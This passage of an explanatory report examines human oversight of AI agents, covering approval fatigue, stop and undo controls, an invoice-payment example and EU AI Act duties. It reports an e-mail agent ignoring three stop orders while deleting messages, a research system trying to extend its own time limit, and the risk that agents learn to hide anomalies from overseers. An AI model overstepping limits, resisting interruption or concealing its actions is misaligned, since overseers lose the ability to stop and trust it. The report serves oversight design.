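| Fewer prompts | Approval fatigue | Did not improve protection in Yan's experiment | Nobody sees a harmful action that the software lets through |
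| Risk tiers | Approval fatigue | Practitioners say they read risky requests more carefully | Software has to recognise the risk |
| Plan review | Approval fatigue | Users reject 39% of plans | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Rotation and breaks | Vigilance decline and approval fatigue | Indirect: catch rates were lower after many prompts | More staff and more handovers |
| Unaided practice | Loss of skill | None measured; the idea comes from aviation | Slower work |

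Yan tested two ways of reducing prompts. In one group, participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They received about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% among people who reviewed every action individually. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of such actions when the assistant asked.

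In another group, a model approved routine actions and sent ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants blocked 54%, so fewer prompts did not make them noticeably more careful. But the session had only 18 actions, so there was little fatigue to relieve.

Risk tiers reserve human review for the most dangerous actions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of practitioners said they check requests more carefully when the agent asks to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. But people may disagree about what counts as risky. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes. The pragmatic one rated 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one rated 45 safe.

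Some actions are also dangerous only because of what the agent did earlier. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the file contains the raw invoices. A system that rates each action separately would probably put this request in the lowest risk tier.

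In one experiment, people who saw only a short description approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the user's original instruction, the file's history and the combined effect approved 24%. They took about 33 seconds per decision instead of 16, and refused slightly more harmless requests. People who saw the same facts in a plain log did nearly as well, and the remaining difference could be due to chance, so most of the improvement came from having the information rather than how it was presented.

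People reject plans much more often than single commands, perhaps because a plan gives them more to judge. Reviewing a plan would probably not have helped in the PocketOS case, though.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to other work before their attention fades, along with enforced breaks and shared shifts. If fatigue caused the whole decline in Anthropic's experiment, replacing the testers before the fiftieth prompt might have kept their catch rate near 17%. Rotation therefore can't help much if reviewers miss most dangerous commands even when fresh.

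To counter automation bias, which none of these remedies addresses directly, Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the agent's. The benefits case worker would estimate an applicant's yearly income first and then compare it with the draft. She would be more likely to notice the error about seasonal wages. But she would have to do part of the agent's work herself, so the office could do this only for important or randomly chosen cases.

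Unaided practice takes longer to have an effect. Mitchell and colleagues and the World Economic Forum piece both recommend that people regularly do the work without AI, as pilots regularly fly without the autopilot. The case worker might decide three of her 60 files a day without seeing a draft. If each took half an hour instead of seven and a half minutes, she would spend over an hour more on them each day. Unless her manager lowered the target of 60, she would have to make up the time by checking the other 57 less carefully.

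## What must an overseer be able to stop, change or undo?

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay 200 supplier invoices, and an accounts clerk oversees it. She notices a wrong payment and refuses it, but she might also need to correct it. The agent may have made the same mistake in earlier payments and may be about to repeat it, so she might also need to halt the remaining payments and recover money already sent. In most companies she would need other people's help to do all this.

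### Nine powers, from one action to the whole deployment

The table lists an overseer's possible powers roughly in order of reach.

| Power | What it needs technically | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one action | Software that holds the action until somebody answers | The user or an assigned reviewer |
| Edit one action | A form where a person can change details, such as the amount, before the action runs | The user or an assigned reviewer |
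| Pause the run | A saved record of progress, so that the run can continue later | The user or the operations team |
| Take over | A list of what the agent has finished, and a way to do the rest by hand | Someone who knows the job |
| Withdraw credentials | A separate login for the agent, which the other system checks at every action | IT staff or the owner of the other system |
| End the process | Access to the computer or cloud service where the agent runs | IT staff or the cloud provider |
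| Reverse effects | A copy of the earlier state, or a cancel function in the affected system | The owner of the affected system |
| Compensate for harm | Records of who was affected, plus money and staff | Management |
| Suspend the whole deployment | A list of every running agent, and a switch that reaches them all | A senior manager or the provider |

The clerk probably has only the first few. Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers also have the authority to revoke an agent's access to tools, roll back actions it has prepared but not yet released, and switch the work to manual.

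The strongest intervention isn't always the best. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues describe a "containment ladder" from IBM. Its early steps limit how often an agent can use its tools and block its access to sensitive resources. Only a critical case justifies shutting the agent down permanently. A single wrong amount needs correcting, but payments to an unknown account justify blocking the agent's access to the bank immediately, before anyone knows the cause.

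Withdrawing credentials can stop payments even if the agent ignores every message, because the bank enforces the block. But if the agent uses the clerk's login, the block also locks her out of the account she needs to inspect. Reid and colleagues therefore advise against letting agents use shared credentials or those of the person they work for. The bank also has to check the agent's permission at every payment. If it checks only when the run starts, the agent may be able to keep paying after the company withdraws its access.

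### Confirming an action or changing it

Suppose the agent misreads a €1,900 invoice and requests approval to pay €19,000. If the clerk can only approve or reject the payment, she rejects it, and the agent may misread the invoice again on its next attempt. If she can edit the request, she corrects the amount and the run continues.

Bengio and colleagues give examples of products that offer both options. Amazon's Bedrock Agents has "user confirmation", which asks a person to approve the proposed action, and "return of control", which lets them change the action's details or add information first. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject a tool call. OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation, but it also required the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as e-mail and declined some high-risk tasks.

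Return of control is most useful when the person knows something the agent doesn't, such as a discount agreed by phone. Many people may want this option even when software only lets them approve or reject. For example, some Claude Code users reject a plan so that they can ask for a different approach.

Editing demands more of the overseer than refusing does. The clerk has to know the right amount, not just that €19,000 is wrong, and she can mistype it. The software then has to pass the change to the agent, or the agent may record a payment of €19,000 in the company's books. Bengio and colleagues describe what the products offer but don't compare how many mistakes people catch with each option.

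### Asking an agent to stop and making it stop

Summer Yue's e-mail agent shows the difference between a request to the model and a control outside it. In her screenshot of the conversation, described by Willison (2026), she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one of which included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

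The screenshot supports her account, but retellings differ. AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* states only that the agent "attempted" to delete e-mails. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as telling a conference that the agent deleted Yue's "entire inbox". The figure of hundreds lies between these versions, but it comes from the agent's own message in the Hindustan Times.

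Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction accounts for why it started deleting without approval, but not for why three orders to stop had no effect. OpenClaw's current documentation suggests a reason. According to *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, the software ends the run if the whole message matches a listed phrase, such as "stop" or "abort". By default, it passes any other message to the model, which takes it into account at its next step. If one command loops through an entire mailbox, the model may not reach that step until the emails have been deleted.

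OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to its list of stop phrases in a version numbered 24 February, the day after Willison shared Yue's post. The current list also includes "stop don't do anything", so all three of her orders should now end a run. When she sent them, they may have gone to the model instead of triggering the control outside it. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the release notes don't mention her and the software may have handled messages not on the list differently in February.

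Afterwards, the agent told her that it had written her rule into a memory file "as a hard rule" and that the mistake wouldn't happen again. But a rule in a memory file is still a request to the model. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, sub-agents (helper agents that an agent starts) don't currently receive that file.

Bengio and colleagues report that Singapore's technology regulator recommends running an agent's kill switch in a separate layer that the agent can't tamper with. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose a similar separation for permissions in *Agent-Native Applications* and have built a prototype of the core parts. A component between the agent and its tools checks their interactions against written rules, so enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's restraint. In tests, some AI systems have acted against interruptions or limits. Passi and Singh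 cite one, a research system that tried to extend its own time limit.

### Why a stop may leave work running

Stopping an AI agent can be harder than stopping a factory robot, which is a single machine. An agent's work may be spread across several programs and companies, and ending the main process doesn't necessarily end the rest.

Sub-agents can keep running after the agent that started them has stopped, so Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent pass the stop signal on to any sub-agents it has started.

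Even then, the signal may not reach everything. In OpenClaw, typing "/stop" cancels the work in that chat, clears its queue and cancels the active sub-agents, but commands that the agent deliberately started in the background can keep running. Restarting OpenClaw's central program isn't a reliable way to stop the agent either, because interrupted sub-agents can resume afterwards unless a user explicitly stopped them.

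The overseer also needs to know whether the stop worked. OpenClaw reports how many sub-agents it stopped and how many it failed to stop, and treats an incomplete cancellation as an error. A button that changes to "stopped" as soon as she presses it confirms only that the software received her request.

No control over the agent can recall an instruction that another company has already received. If the agent has scheduled a midnight payment with the bank, someone has to cancel it there.

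### An agent stopped after 120 of 200 invoices

Suppose each of the 200 invoices is for €1,500. The company has already paid 20 of them, so paying them again would cost €30,000. The clerk discovers the problem and stops the agent after it has sent 120 payments.

| Status when she stops the agent | Invoices | Already paid before | What she can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier has the money | 90 | 9 | Ask for a refund |
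| The bank will transfer the money tonight | 29 | 3 | Cancel at the bank |
| The agent sent the payment but got no reply | 1 | 0 | Find out whether the bank received it |
| The agent has not sent the payment | 80 | 8 | Remove the duplicates from the list |

Stopping the agent prevents eight duplicate payments, worth €12,000. Cancelling three more at the bank saves another €4,500, if someone with access to the account does it before tonight. Nine suppliers already have the other €13,500. If seven of them return the money, the company loses €3,000.

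A careless restart could cost far more. If a colleague runs the whole job again, the agent could send the first 120 payments, worth €180,000, a second time. If the agent instead continues from invoice 121 and the payment without a reply never reached the bank, one supplier will go unpaid. The company can prevent both mistakes by giving each payment a unique reference, having the bank reject repeats, and checking any payment whose status is unclear before the agent resumes.

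### What is a safe state?

A safe state is a condition in which the system can remain without causing further harm while people decide what to do. Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act also refers to a halt "in a safe state". In the invoice example, a safe state means that no more payments leave, the clerk knows the status of all 200, the company's books match the bank's records and nothing can restart by itself. Someone must also be able to pay urgent invoices by hand, since a supplier may refuse to deliver if it isn't paid.

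The timing of a stop affects whether the system ends up in a safe state. Suppose an agent records a transfer between two company accounts by subtracting the money from one and then adding it to the other. If the agent is stopped between these steps, the money appears in neither account. Software can prevent this by ensuring that either both steps take effect or neither does, and by finishing the current transfer before it pauses.

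In an emergency, though, waiting may be the wrong choice. If the agent is sending money to a fraudster, the clerk should be able to stop the agent immediately and correct the books later. She needs two controls, one that pauses the agent after the current payment and one that stops it at once.

Some systems are dangerous to stop. A patient who depends on automated insulin delivery still needs insulin after a doctor switches the system off. A safe shutdown therefore requires another way to deliver insulin and a person ready to take over. An organisation has to arrange both beforehand, because an overseer can't train a replacement during a failure.

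### Stopping is not undoing

Stopping an agent limits future harm but doesn't undo its past actions. Bengio and colleagues assign responsibility for reversing those actions to whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both. This works well for files on the deployer's own computers but less well for invoices the agent has paid, because suppliers can refuse to return the money.

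Google Cloud suggests "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that someone can reverse them together. If the agent changes 50 customer records, the software can restore all 50 at once from earlier versions. But if the agent also e-mails the customers, restoring the records won't remove the messages from their inboxes.

Restoring data can cause harm too. Suppose an agent damages an online shop's database at nine in the morning, and at noon the staff restore a copy from midnight. This repairs the damage but loses every order placed that morning, unless the staff kept a separate record. The agent must also have no access to the backup, unlike the agent at PocketOS.

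When nobody can reverse an action, the organisation can only compensate the people it affected. If the benefits office wrongly stops a family's payments for a month, it can later pay the missed money and any late fee on the rent, but the family will still have gone a month with too little money for food.

### Kill functions in financial trading

Financial firms faced a similar problem before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital began using faulty trading software. According to a 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, the software sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million.

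Knight's staff made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which triggered the fault there too. In an emergency, overseers need a stop they can use safely before they understand the cause.

Article 12 of EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have such a control. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it is connected to. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader responsible for each order. The power to cancel covers instructions the firm has already sent to others, which an agent's stop button often doesn't cancel.

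The rule is a useful but limited precedent for AI agents. A kill function cancels waiting orders but leaves completed trades in place, so it would have reduced Knight's loss only if someone had used it early. Knight's failure happened in the United States, years before the EU rule applied, so it illustrates the need for a kill function but doesn't test whether the rule works.

Trading is also an easier case, because exchanges have standard procedures for cancelling an order. If an agent has booked a hotel, changed a customer record and sent an e-mail, the overseer needs a different procedure to undo each action, and there may be none for the e-mail.

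### Suspending every agent at once

If the fault is in the model or its settings, every copy of the agent may have it, and the organisation may have to suspend them all. This is difficult even for the company that built the model. OpenAI, for example, missed one version in its first shutdown after the Hugging Face attack.

A deployer whose departments have each bought or built their own agents may find it even harder to locate them all. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running agent a permanent identity of its own, linked to a named person accountable for that agent. The deployer can then see which copies are still running and whom to call about them.

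While the invoice agent is suspended, suppliers wait for their money or staff pay them by hand. The person who decides on suspensions should therefore not be the manager who has to meet the payment deadline.

After a suspension, the organisation can restore the agent's powers in stages. It could first let the invoice agent read invoices and draft payments, then send small payments with the clerk's approval, and only later pay suppliers by itself. Bengio and colleagues advise relaxing approval requirements based on how well an agent has been shown to perform, and the same principle can apply here. Before the invoice agent sends any money again, the company could test it on a list that includes invoices that have already been paid.

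## What does the EU AI Act require?

The EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, and deployers to assign suitable people to do so. Whether these duties apply to an agent depends on its purpose rather than its autonomy, so they cover an agent that screens job applicants but usually not one that pays invoices.

### Which agents the Act covers

The Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are broad enough to cover them. The usual rules therefore apply, although the Commission calls its thinking on regulating agents "only preliminary".

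An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess. Or its intended purpose can appear in Annex III, a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for essential public benefits. The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system.

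Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, sort nine common types of agent by the rules they trigger. A recruitment agent is high-risk. An agent that processes invoices is high-risk only if it also assesses people's creditworthiness. Applied to the agents discussed so far, the rules give roughly this result:

| Agent | Do the high-risk duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Screens job applicants | Yes, because recruitment is on the list |
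| Drafts decisions on benefits | Yes, because eligibility for essential public benefits is on the list |
| Pays supplier invoices | Normally not |
| Writes and runs code, as at PocketOS | Normally not |
| Tidies a private mailbox, like Summer Yue's | No |

Article 2(10), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts private users, so Yue would have had no oversight duties in any case. The Act's oversight rules therefore probably would not have covered the agents that deleted Yue's e-mails and PocketOS's database, regardless of the damage they did.

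Many providers sell agents for office work in general, which makes the intended purpose harder to determine. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat such an agent as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude the listed uses. Banning recruitment uses in the terms of service won't help a provider whose advertisement shows the agent ranking CVs. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) calls this approach a very significant expansion of the high-risk rules.

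If the provider excludes recruitment everywhere and an employer still uses the agent to screen applicants, the employer has changed the agent's intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties under Article 25. The employer would then have to make sure the agent has the oversight features the Act requires and find someone to use them.

The European Commission published its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026, and the public consultation ran until 23 July. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), a legal briefing, still cited the guidelines as a draft on 12 November. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

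### Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the class

A provider might add an "approve" button to its job-screening agent and then argue that the high-risk rules don't apply because a person makes every decision and the agent only gives advice.

The European Commission rejects this argument in its draft guidelines. In its view, human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. The Act requires human oversight because a system is high-risk, so a provider can't use that oversight to show that the system isn't high-risk.

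The human's role can still matter indirectly. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. What people do before and after the system's step can help show that its task is narrow. Hogan Lovells gives the example of a tool that only checks applicants' professional accreditations against an official register. A system that profiles people can never be exempt, and an agent that scores applicants on their CVs probably profiles them.

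Splitting the work among several agents doesn't help the provider either. If one agent reads the CVs, another ranks them and a third drafts the rejections, the Commission would assess all three as a single system, because their linked actions serve a listed purpose.

### What Article 14 asks for

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026, when that year's amendment to the Act took effect. The amendment changed the date the article starts to apply, but not its wording.

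Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Because the rule concerns design, a provider can comply even if a customer assigns nobody to oversee the system, though the customer would be breaking Article 26.

Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters most where such risks remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. The Act therefore treats oversight as a supplement to those requirements.

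Paragraph 3 requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. An agent that sends rejections by itself should therefore have stronger oversight than one that only suggests a ranking. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. This gives providers considerable latitude, and writing "a trained employee must check each rejection" costs much less than building a screen for those checks.

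Paragraph 4 of Article 14 lists five things that the system must enable an overseer to do, which the example below illustrates. None of them requires a person to approve each action (human in the loop), so an overseer can instead monitor the system and intervene when needed (human on the loop).

Paragraph 5, the exception, covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Suppose the law allows a football stadium to compare visitors' faces with photographs of banned fans. If the system reports a match, the stewards may not turn the visitor away until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A lock that opens when an employee steps up to a sensor is different because the employee takes part knowingly. Hogan Lovells says the draft guidelines don't count this as remote identification.

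The word "separately" is important, because a second person who sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match may simply agree.

EU or national law can exempt uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule as disproportionate. These include some of the uses where a false match does the most harm, because it can lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim. Waiting for a second check could be dangerous when the police are looking for an armed attacker, but the exemption isn't limited to emergencies.

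### What the provider builds and the deployer staffs

Article 14 depends on two other duties of the provider. Article 12 requires the system to keep logs, and Article 13 requires instructions that explain, among other things, what the system can and can't do. Without the logs and instructions, an overseer would have little information for judging how the system is working.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a guide on how companies might meet Article 14. It recommends logging, for each decision, both the action the system proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally chose. An auditor could then see how often, and in which cases, the person disagreed with the system.

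Article 26 requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support" (activeMind.legal, *Article 26*). Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) adds that deployers must monitor the system's operation. If there is a risk, they must inform those concerned and suspend use of the system.

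| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Writes them, including the system's limits | Follows them |
| Evidence | Builds the logs and the screen | Monitors the system's operation |
| People | Specifies what overseers should do | Chooses, trains, authorises and supports them |
| Level of autonomy, according to AESIA | Builds the controls for each level | Chooses the level for its own use |
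| Stopping | Builds a way to halt the system safely | Suspends use in case of risk |

In the benefits office, the IT department wouldn't act on the case worker's request. Article 26 doesn't give her a personal right to switch the agent off, because the duty to suspend falls on the office as a whole. But the office risks breaking the law if it knows of a fault that could leave families without money and keeps the agent running while it waits for more cases. The case worker could also argue that she lacks the "necessary authority" if nobody has to respond when she reports a fault.

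Some deployers have further duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers at work. Public authorities must also follow registration rules.

### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to fill ten nursing posts, and 300 people apply. The agent reads their CVs, ranks them, questions the top candidates by chat, books interviews and drafts 240 rejections. It sends the rejections at 6 p.m. unless the recruiter overseeing it intervenes. Article 14(4) would require the agent's provider to enable her to do five things. The last column gives invented examples of features that would help.

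| Article 14(4) | What the recruiter must be able to do | A feature that would help |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the agent's abilities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong | A warning that it often misreads foreign diplomas, and a daily count of rejections by reason |
| (b) | Stay aware that she may rely on it too much | Practice sessions with deliberately wrong rankings |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | A note that a score of 62 means the applicant meets 62% of the criteria, not that they have a 62% chance of doing well |
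| (d) | Disregard, override or reverse its output, or not use the agent at all | A button that moves a rejected applicant to the interview list |
| (e) | Intervene or bring the agent to a halt in a safe state | A stop control that holds all unsent e-mails and lists whom the agent has already contacted |

Suppose the agent rejects a nurse who trained in Portugal because it doesn't recognise her diploma. Because of the warning under (a), the recruiter knows to look closely at such cases. The explanation under (c) shows "qualification: not met", and the recruiter sees from the CV that this is wrong. She uses (d) to invite the nurse to an interview. When she finds the same mistake in four more rejections, she uses (e) to hold the whole batch until someone has checked every foreign diploma.

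The features work well together here, but (b) requires only that she can stay aware of automation bias, and people who know about a bias may still have it. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, for example, were poor judges of their own reliance on the AI. Practice with wrong rankings is more useful because it shows whether she catches them.

The power to "reverse" in (d) may also help a rejected applicant less than she hopes, because it applies to the system's output, such as the decision to reject her. If the agent sent a nurse a rejection on Monday and she accepted another job on Wednesday, the recruiter can change the record but the hospital has still lost her. The requirement for a stop button in (e) is more demanding, because the agent must come to a halt "in a safe state". For this agent, that should mean at least that it sends no more e-mails and the recruiter knows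 which applicants have already received one.

All five points apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider may argue that a simple system doesn't need every feature. That argument would be hard to make for this agent, which can reject hundreds of people in one evening.

### Does the Act require enough time?

Compared with the four things an overseer needs, the Act's text is fairly complete on three and silent on the fourth.

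| What the overseer needs | Where the Act provides for it | What the text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Article 26(2); the right not to use the system in Article 14(4)(d) | Protection for overseers whose refusals cost the organisation time or money |
| Evidence | Articles 12 and 13; Article 14(4)(a) and (c) | An independent source to check the system against |
| Time | Not mentioned in Article 14 | Review time and workload |
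| Intervention power | Article 14(4)(d) and (e) | Repairing effects outside the system |

The Act also does not expressly require the overseer to want to prevent harm, which Sterz and colleagues consider essential. They argue that their four conditions are more general and more useful in practice than the Act's provisions.

The lack of an explicit time requirement matters in the hospital example. Reviewing the 240 rejections at four minutes each would take the recruiter 16 hours. If her manager gives her two hours, she has 30 seconds for each. She has been trained, she may overrule the agent and the stop control works, so the hospital appears to have met every requirement that the Act spells out. Whether it has complied depends on how broadly one interprets "effectively overseen" and "necessary support".

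On a broad reading, the hospital has broken the law, because oversight is supposed to prevent or minimise risks and a recruiter who can't open most of the CVs will prevent few of them. Article 26 lists support in addition to competence, training and authority, so support must mean something more. Time is an obvious candidate, since the other three are of little use without it.

On a narrow reading, the hospital has complied. Article 14 is about how the provider designs the system, and the provider can't control how many recruiters a hospital employs. "Support" could mean technical help or a colleague to consult. Article 26(3) also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. Lawmakers could have written a workload limit if they had wanted one. It would be harsh to fine an employer for breaking a limit it had no way of knowing.

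The broad reading fits the purpose of the rules better. Article 26(3) gives the narrow reading less support than it first appears to, because it lets deployers decide how to organise their resources for "implementing the human oversight measures" but doesn't let them skip those measures. However, the broad reading doesn't establish how much review time is enough. A court could easily find that six seconds per applicant is too little for effective oversight, but it would find it much harder to choose between two minutes and four.

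A provider could settle the question for its own product. If its instructions say that one person should review no more than 15 rejections an hour, Article 26(1) requires the deployer to follow that limit. But such a limit makes the agent more expensive to use, so few providers are likely to set one while their competitors don't. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers, which could settle the question for everyone.

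### Can a program be the overseer?

In Anthropic's experiment, an automated reviewer stopped many more dangerous commands than human testers did, so a provider might reasonably ask whether it could use such a program to meet Article 14.

A program alone can't meet the Act's human oversight requirements. Article 14 requires that "natural persons", meaning human beings, can oversee the system, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people. For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) requires two people, so one person and a program aren't enough.

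The Act is less clear about how much of the oversight work a program may do under a person's supervision. Article 14(3) allows providers to build oversight measures into the system, and an automated reviewer could be one of them. In the hospital, a second program could check all 240 rejections and send the recruiter the 30 most doubtful, which would give her four minutes for each in her two hours. As long as she can also look at the other 210 and stop the batch, a natural person can still oversee the system, probably better than before.

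The opposite view is that the recruiter oversees only the 30 cases she sees. If the program wrongly passes the Portuguese nurse's rejection, the recruiter has the power to overrule it but no reason to look at it. A provider could address this by also showing her a random sample of the rejections the program passed, so that she finds out what it misses.

The recruiter might also have to oversee the reviewer program. Under the draft guidelines' rule on combined systems, a program that helps decide who gets rejected would probably count as part of the screening system. She would then need to know the program's limits too, and be able to overrule it.

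A program can also help a provider meet the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness, which don't have to be met by people. An automated reviewer that stops most mistakes leaves fewer for the recruiter to find, but a recruiter is still needed.

### The draft standard on human oversight

Article 14 sets goals and leaves the technical detail to European standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard counts as compliant with the matching requirements once the EU has published the standard in its Official Journal. A provider may use another method but must then show that it is good enough.

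The standard for human oversight under Article 14 is still a draft. Earlier plans put human oversight in the same document as logging and transparency, but it now has a separate one, prEN 18229-3. Germany's standards institute published the draft on 7 August 2026 and opened it to public comments until 7 October. By late October, only one of the standards for the Act, on quality management, had appeared in final form.

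The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the draft takes up several things that Article 14 leaves out:

- It has clauses on the "reaction timeframe" and on "overload and conflict", which suggests that its drafters think effective oversight depends on time and workload.
- Another clause deals with systems where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. An agent that can delete a database in nine seconds would be a good example.
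- The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring.
- It covers testing for automation bias as well as awareness of it.
- Disregarding, overriding and reversing an output each have their own functional requirements, and so does the transition to a safe state.
- For remote biometric identification, it covers the independence of the reviewers and ways to block matches that nobody has reviewed.

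These headings partly support the broad reading of "effectively overseen". A clause on overload might set a firm limit, or it might only require the provider to document the problem. The text could also change after the public comments. A standard can't add duties to the Act, so a provider that complies by another method isn't bound by any workload limits in the standard.

In a report cited by Nannini and colleagues, The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, predicted that the standards under development "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". That prediction predates the August draft, so it may not apply to that version.

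### The Spanish guide

AESIA's guide is more concrete than the Act but isn't binding. The agency last revised it in December 2025, before the amendment, and plans to update it. The guide's examples are an insulin pump and a system that proposes financial aid for families, which is very similar to the benefits agent.

The guide usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems. In the aid example, a public official looks at each application and validates the amount. AESIA advises against having a person step in only after the system has acted, because some harm to fundamental rights is hard to reverse. It would probably object to the hospital's agent, which sends rejections at six o'clock whether or not the recruiter has looked at them.

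This advice goes further than Article 14, which doesn't require approval of every decision. The benefit is that a family doesn't lose its money while an official is still reading the file. But AESIA recommends it even where the number of decisions is high, without specifying how much time an official should have for each. An office could follow the advice and still have an official who approves 400 files a day without reading them.

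The guide's best answer to this problem is a "forced error mode", a function that makes the system produce some wrong outputs on purpose. The provider builds it in, and the deployer switches it on before the launch and during training, only in a test environment so that no real applicant suffers. In the aid example, the system proposes an amount that doesn't match a family's income. The official is supposed to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right amount.

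Unlike a course certificate, this tests the skill an overseer needs. However, officials in a test environment may expect errors and look harder than they would in routine work. A good result therefore shows that they are able to catch such mistakes, but they may still miss them on the job.

AESIA also wants every high-risk system to have an immediate shutdown mechanism and a plan for continuing the work without the system. Under such a plan, the hospital would need someone who can still read 300 applications by hand.

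### Can today's agents comply at all?

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. An agent drifts when its behaviour changes during use, for instance because it stores memories or adapts to feedback.

Suppose the hospital's agent stores in its memory which applicants the recruiter chose to interview. After six months it favours graduates of two nursing schools, although nobody has changed the software. The provider's instructions no longer describe the agent correctly, so the recruiter lacks the proper understanding of it that Article 14(4)(a) requires. If the logs contain only the final scores, nobody can find out when the change began or what caused it.

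The law also distinguishes between changes the provider planned for and a "substantial modification", which can bring new duties. Nobody can tell whether an agent has been substantially modified unless they can trace how it has changed.

The conclusion is convincing for agents like this one, but it depends on the drift being untraceable. The Act's definition of an AI system expressly allows for systems that adapt after deployment, so drift alone can't make an agent illegal. A provider could also make the drift traceable by erasing the agent's memory after each vacancy, keeping the same version of the language model, or having the agent rank the same 50 test applications every week and comparing the results. Nannini and colleagues' claim would then no longer apply. It is unclear how many agents on the market drift in ways their providers can't trace.

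A second problem raised in their paper is that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, may teach agents to evade oversight. If an agent scores better when nobody interrupts it, it may learn to avoid actions that prompt a question. Article 14 relies on an overseer who can detect anomalies, which would be much harder with an agent that has learned to hide them.

Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers first list all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. The list is useful even to a reader who rejects their conclusion. The hospital can't build a stop control that holds every e-mail and calendar booking unless it knows every system the agent can use to make them.

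### Dates and fines

The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, partly because the standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so they won't move automatically if the standards are late again.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
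| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment and public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts |

A high-risk system already on sale before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The hospital's agent could stay outside Article 14 for years if the provider starts selling it in November 2027 and doesn't change its design. But providers often replace the language model inside an agent, and that might count as a significant change. The Commission's draft guidelines give systems used by public authorities a final deadline of 2 August 2030 to comply.

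The often-quoted maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, applies to banned practices. For breaches of the transparency duties, Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* (2026) gives a maximum of €15 million or 3%. Article 99 of the Act sets the same maximum for providers and deployers who breach their high-risk duties, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million for failing to assign a competent overseer.

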